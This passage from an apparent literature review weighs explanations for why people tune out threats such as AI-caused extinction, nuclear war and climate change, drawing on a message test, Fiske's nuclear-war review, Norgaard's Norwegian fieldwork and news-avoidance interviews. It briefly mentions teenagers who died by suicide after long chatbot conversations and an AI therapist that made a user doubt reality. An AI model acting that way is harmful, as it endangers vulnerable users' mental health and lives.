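| Rational deprioritisation | She thinks it is a real possibility and sees no remedy, but isn't distressed |
| Disbelief | She thinks it is very unlikely, and might act if she changed her mind |
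| Low relevance | She thinks it might happen, but too far off to affect her or her family |
| Poor wording | She would find a different message on the same theme compelling |

The test could check only the last of these, and only roughly, by including three messages on each theme. It did not measure the beliefs and feelings in the other rows, so it can't distinguish avoidance from disbelief or low relevance. Disbelief has some independent support as an explanation, because Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which both the public and experts considered catastrophic risks from AI unlikely, and someone who thinks a danger is very unlikely has no need to avoid information about it.

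Other results from the test make the explanation about death less convincing. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, even though such weapons are a more familiar reminder of death than a future AI. People in focus groups responded strongly to the theme of children and repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Thinking about someone else's death differs from thinking about one's own, but these people did not avoid a frightening subject.

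Trippenbach and colleagues also mention *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion and policy. They argue that it had this effect because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If so, people can pay attention to a danger that threatens everyone with death, provided they can imagine it. That makes low relevance a likelier explanation than emotional shutdown for why extinction came last.

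Differences in control could also explain the ranking. A parent can take away a child's phone and a worker can retrain, but neither has an obvious way to reduce the risk of extinction. The focus groups suggest that a sense of control can also keep people out of politics. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment to political action, because they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A worried accountant may take an evening course and never write to her representative, even though she found the jobs message most compelling.

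The wording of individual messages may also have affected the results, since each theme had only three. One message, in which a speaker says that AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme's average was about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. A badly written message on extinction could have had a similar effect on that theme, although the researchers found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

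Researchers could improve the test by first asking people how likely they thought extinction was, how much it frightened them, and whether they thought they or a large group of people could prevent it. After participants chose among the messages, the researchers could offer everyone a short free article on each theme and record which ones they opened. If frightened people who believed the danger was real but couldn't be prevented opened the extinction article least often, that would support the emotional shutdown explanation. If calm people who thought it couldn't be prevented skipped the article just as often, fear would not be needed to explain the result.

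Researchers could also survey the same people again a few months later. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, and a similar panel could show whether people begin to feel less control over AI before or after they stop following it.

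## Interviews and fieldwork with people living under a threat

In an interview, people can explain why they feel powerless over a danger and how they keep it off their minds, which they can't do by ticking boxes in a survey. A researcher who spends months in their town can also compare their answers with what they talk about at meetings and in the street. But interviewers and fieldworkers meet few people and rarely choose them at random.

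### Numb, or just not worried

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and described people in shock, unable to respond rationally to what was around them, a condition he called psychic numbing. The sociologist Kari Norgaard, in *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, explains that Lifton later applied the term to everyone who lives with nuclear weapons. He argued that we know we could all die at any moment but keep to our routines as though we didn't know this, which he called the "absurdity of the double life".

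Hiroshima survivors had terrible memories to shut out, while most Americans in the 1980s had only read about nuclear war or seen it in films. Numbness is also hard to detect, because people who have shut out their fear and people who never felt much will both say they aren't worried.

The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed what people believed, felt and did about nuclear war in the chapter *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) and in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987). She drew on more than 50 studies, mostly surveys. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average, and about 70% of Americans rated their own chance of surviving one as poor. Yet most people seldom worried about it. Although 77% of people supported a freeze on both sides' weapons, few went as far as signing a petition.

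Antinuclear activists thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day and believed that citizens working together could help prevent it. Their attitudes were only somewhat stronger than other people's, so Fiske attributes their activism mainly to how often they thought about the subject and how much influence they felt they had. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, believed that war was likely and that nobody could prevent it. But they felt they had control over how it would affect them, expected to live through it, and reported little worry.

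Fiske warns that worried researchers may assume everyone else must be worried too, and conclude that people who seem calm are repressing their fear. She compares the average American to a friend with cancer who has a one-in-three chance of dying, believes she can't change her odds, and carries on with her life. Some people call the friend brave, and others say she is in denial. Fiske thinks staying fairly calm and inactive is "not irrational" if people are right that their activism would change nothing.

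This argument shows that calm can be reasonable, but not that people became calm by reasoning. Fiske describes one group who may have reasoned their way to calm. In a preliminary survey, "altruistic fatalists" thought nuclear war was quite possible and that nobody could prevent it. They had decided to work for the good of humanity in the meantime, and they reported little anxiety. Witte's model doesn't account for such people. Lifton could reply that their calm is a form of numbness.

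After the television film *The Day After* was broadcast in 1983, people thought more about nuclear war and were far less likely to say they put it out of their minds. They also felt more hopeless, and some felt more worried. Some called a toll-free number or contacted antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information, even though fear control should have led them to push the subject away, because the film offered no remedy and did not make viewers feel more able to influence events. Within several weeks, people were thinking about nuclear war no more than before.

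This response suggests that people had been inattentive rather than secretly terrified. But viewers chose to watch, and those most determined not to think about the bomb may have turned the film off. The studies Fiske reviewed also found no change in views on arms control or defence spending, which contradicts Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that the film affected public opinion.

Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War?*, also trace inaction to the sense that one person's actions don't matter. They add that people who see no difference between the results of acting and not acting may lose the ability to recognise real threats. Someone who sensibly stops following a danger she can't influence might therefore miss another that she could do something about.

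### A warm winter in Norway

Norgaard did her fieldwork in 2000 and 2001 in a rural community in western Norway, which she gave the pseudonym Bygdaby. She describes it in *We Don't Really Want to Know* (2006) and in the book *Living in Denial* (2011). That winter the first snow fell in late January, about two months late. The ski area opened with artificial snow, and ice fishing was impossible.

Residents often mentioned climate change when chatting about the weather. Norgaard met only one person who said he wasn't concerned about global warming, and nobody who dismissed it as insignificant. But it did not come up at the strategy meetings she attended, even those of environmental groups, and residents didn't press politicians to act. Norgaard wrote in 2006 that the local newspaper didn't discuss it either, although the publisher's summary of *Living in Denial* mentions local newspaper stories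 linking the warm winter to global warming.

These people had accurate beliefs but avoided thinking about them, much like Wojtowicz and colleagues' wilfully inattentive people. Norgaard calls this implicatory denial, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for accepting the facts but not their moral or practical implications. The term does not explain why people do this, and it also covers a resident who has calmly concluded that her small town can't cool the planet.

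Norgaard's main contribution is to describe how residents collectively kept from dwelling on climate change. They concentrated on local problems they could manage and avoided thinking too far ahead. They could mention climate change in a remark about the snow, but it was awkward to discuss. They were also expected to seem tough and in control, which made it hard to admit confusion or fear. Norgaard observes in *Kari Norgaard on denial* that ignoring something obvious can take a lot of work, which suggests that residents were not just saving effort.

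*People want to protect themselves a little bit*, another of Norgaard's articles on the town, reports that residents were avoiding feelings that included helplessness, guilt and a threat to their sense of who they were. One resident, Vigdis, told Norgaard that she often got afraid, depending on how much she thought about the melting ice. Interviews like this provide direct evidence for emotional shutdown, which a count of unread articles can't.

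Guilt complicates the link between tuning out and lack of control. A resident named Eirik felt guilty about driving and flying but wanted his family to have the holidays their friends had. He could have flown less, so he was avoiding a reminder of something he could change. Believing that one person makes no difference could relieve the guilt of someone like him, which fits Salomon and colleagues' experiments on saving energy. When a student named Ingrid said that many people think "I can't do anything about it anyway", she may have been describing their reason for looking away or their excuse for it.

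People may also learn from their neighbours what to ignore. Norgaard cites the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, who argues that once people have learned to ignore something, its irrelevance seems natural. A resident might then sincerely say that climate change has nothing to do with her daily life, without having thought it over or felt afraid. This would fit Liu and Chen's finding that avoidance is more closely related to norms than to anxiety or efficacy.

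Fiske's warning about worried researchers applies to Norgaard, who calls global warming the most serious environmental problem of our time and set out to explain why people don't respond to it. A researcher who thought the problem less urgent might have seen less to explain. National surveys suggest that Norwegians were not very frightened, since the share who were "very much worried" fell from 40% in 1989 to under 10% in 2001. Norgaard could answer that people who have learned not to think about a danger will report less worry. Her interviews show that some residents were afraid, but they don't show that fear kept most of the town quiet.

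### People who rarely see the news

Palmer and Toff (2020), in *What Does It Take to Sustain a News Habit?*, interviewed 43 people in England and 40 in Spain, aged 18 to 49, who saw the news less than once a month or never. Most of the interviews took place at home and lasted about an hour. In both countries, the interviewees described avoiding the news as a sensible choice, because following it took time and effort, upset them, and gave them little they could use.

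Many interviewees finished explaining why they didn't follow the news by saying that they couldn't make a difference anyway, which Palmer and Toff compare to playing a trump card. This may have been their most important reason, or a good way to end an awkward conversation.

Several interviewees saw distress as one of the drawbacks of following the news. Tessa, whose health had suffered from stress at work, said the news might upset her or make her feel stupid. Cristiano, who had two young daughters and had been looking for work for over a year, felt he had too many hardships of his own to take on any more. Fear and a sensible use of attention are compatible explanations for why such people tune out, as they are in the economic models of anticipatory emotion.

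Others gave up because they couldn't follow the news. Kate stopped paying attention to Brexit because she didn't understand it, and Gracie felt she had 30 years to catch up on. They probably tuned out because their confusion made following the news hard work. Shepherd and Kay would expect confused people to trust the government to handle the issue, but these interviewees mostly distrusted politicians, and journalists too.

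Many still relied on a parent or friend who followed the news to tell them about anything important. This suggests they were trying to save attention more than escape dread, though frightened people may also find bad news easier to take from someone they know than from a newsreader.

People who follow the news make many of the same complaints about it as people who avoid it. Palmer and Toff think avoiders avoid it because they don't see keeping up with the news as a duty and don't belong to groups that expect it. So the reasons avoiders give may be sincere without explaining why they avoid the news and others don't.

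Toff and Nielsen, in *How news feels*, emphasise emotion more, concluding that people avoid news partly because they expect it to make them anxious without being relevant to their lives. According to MediaPost's *Consumers Avoid Anxiety-Provoking News, Study Finds*, they too drew on 43 interviews with British news avoiders, apparently the same ones. If so, researchers have used the same interviews to describe news avoidance as both a logical strategy and a response to anxiety, and the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

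In *Avoiding the News* (2023), Toff, Palmer and Nielsen draw on interviews with more than 100 consistent news avoiders in Britain, Spain and the United States. They point out that people explain themselves using reasons they have learned are socially acceptable, and "I can't change anything" may be one of them. Interviews allow more questions than surveys, but they can also make people keener to justify themselves.

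They also found that people often have firm opinions about news they have barely seen. A person who never looks at the news because she expects it to be frightening or useless will not find out if she is wrong.

Larger surveys give less support to the idea that fear makes people tune out. *Who Avoids Climate News?* (2025), which covers eight countries, found that people's negative opinions of the news had more to do with avoidance than their emotions did. Worry did not lead people to avoid climate news, and fear, anger and stress were mostly irrelevant outside India and Japan. The result for India may be relevant to Delhi, although climate news is not the same as a daily smog reading.

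Toff, Palmer and Nielsen think that taking breaks from the news is reasonable but avoiding it altogether is a problem. Women, young people and people from lower social classes are more likely to avoid it consistently. Politicians pay more attention to people who take part in politics, and those people tend to follow the news. Publishers cater to their readers, so people who tune out because they have little influence may end up with even less.

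### Anecdotes from people who worry about AI

A few people who worry about AI have written about their own attention. Their accounts are anecdotes from a forum whose readers take the danger seriously, so they are weak evidence about anyone else. One writer had spent about nine months studying arguments that AI could destroy humanity, and noticed that after a week or two away from the subject it was easy to assume that everything would be fine. Forgetting seemed to take no effort, unlike in Bygdaby. A reader replied that this is a useful skill and suggested thinking about distant dangers at set times, then going back to normal life.

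A campaigner for a pause in AI development had thought about the risk for years without feeling scared. After imagining how it could affect their own life, they cried every few days for about two months. Lifton might call the earlier calm numbness, though the danger may also have been too abstract to frighten anyone. In Fiske's review, activists pictured nuclear war as bodies and burning buildings, while most people described it in more general terms. Even while campaigning and believing that people could still prevent a disaster, the campaigner needed to hide from the subject now and then in order to function.

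### Activists who expect to fail

Some people stay engaged with a danger they doubt anyone can stop. In *Doing the right thing even if you might fail*, Mackay (2024) analysed interviews with 11 environmental activists from student groups at a Canadian university. Four were pessimistic about stopping climate change, and all four gave moral reasons for their activism. One, Alex, didn't expect to succeed but wanted to relieve some of the suffering that climate change would cause.

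All four pessimists gave moral reasons, as did two of the other seven people. If pessimism and moral reasons were unrelated, all four pessimists would be among the six who gave such reasons about one time in 22. This result is suggestive, but the interviewers had not asked about morality, and some answers gave little detail. When one pessimist, Francis, explained what kept activists like them going, the answer was little more than the words "responsibility" and "accountability".

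Mackay then tested whether a sense of duty protects people from the discouraging effect of low collective efficacy. A sample of 368 students provided some evidence that it did, but a representative sample of 1,029 Canadians and two later student samples provided none. An experiment meant to alter people's sense of duty and efficacy changed neither. In all these samples, people who felt a stronger duty were more willing to take part in activism, whatever they thought of its chances of success. So a sense of duty may give people a separate reason to act, without making hopelessness any less discouraging.

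Fiske's activists felt they had more influence than other people did, and the interviews raise the possibility that this feeling is partly a result of activism. Robin, an optimist in Mackay's study, said that activists can't let themselves be hopeless. Some people may become hopeful because they have decided to act. Max, another pessimist, switched between wanting to work for change and wanting to enjoy the time that was left. The study didn't include students who had lost hope and left the groups, so we don't know how common it is to carry on without hope.

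People who expect to fail at one goal may still think they can achieve a smaller one. In 1983, Dutch peace activists protested against nuclear warheads they did not believe they could keep out of the Netherlands, but many were more confident that they could show the government they disapproved of the arms race.
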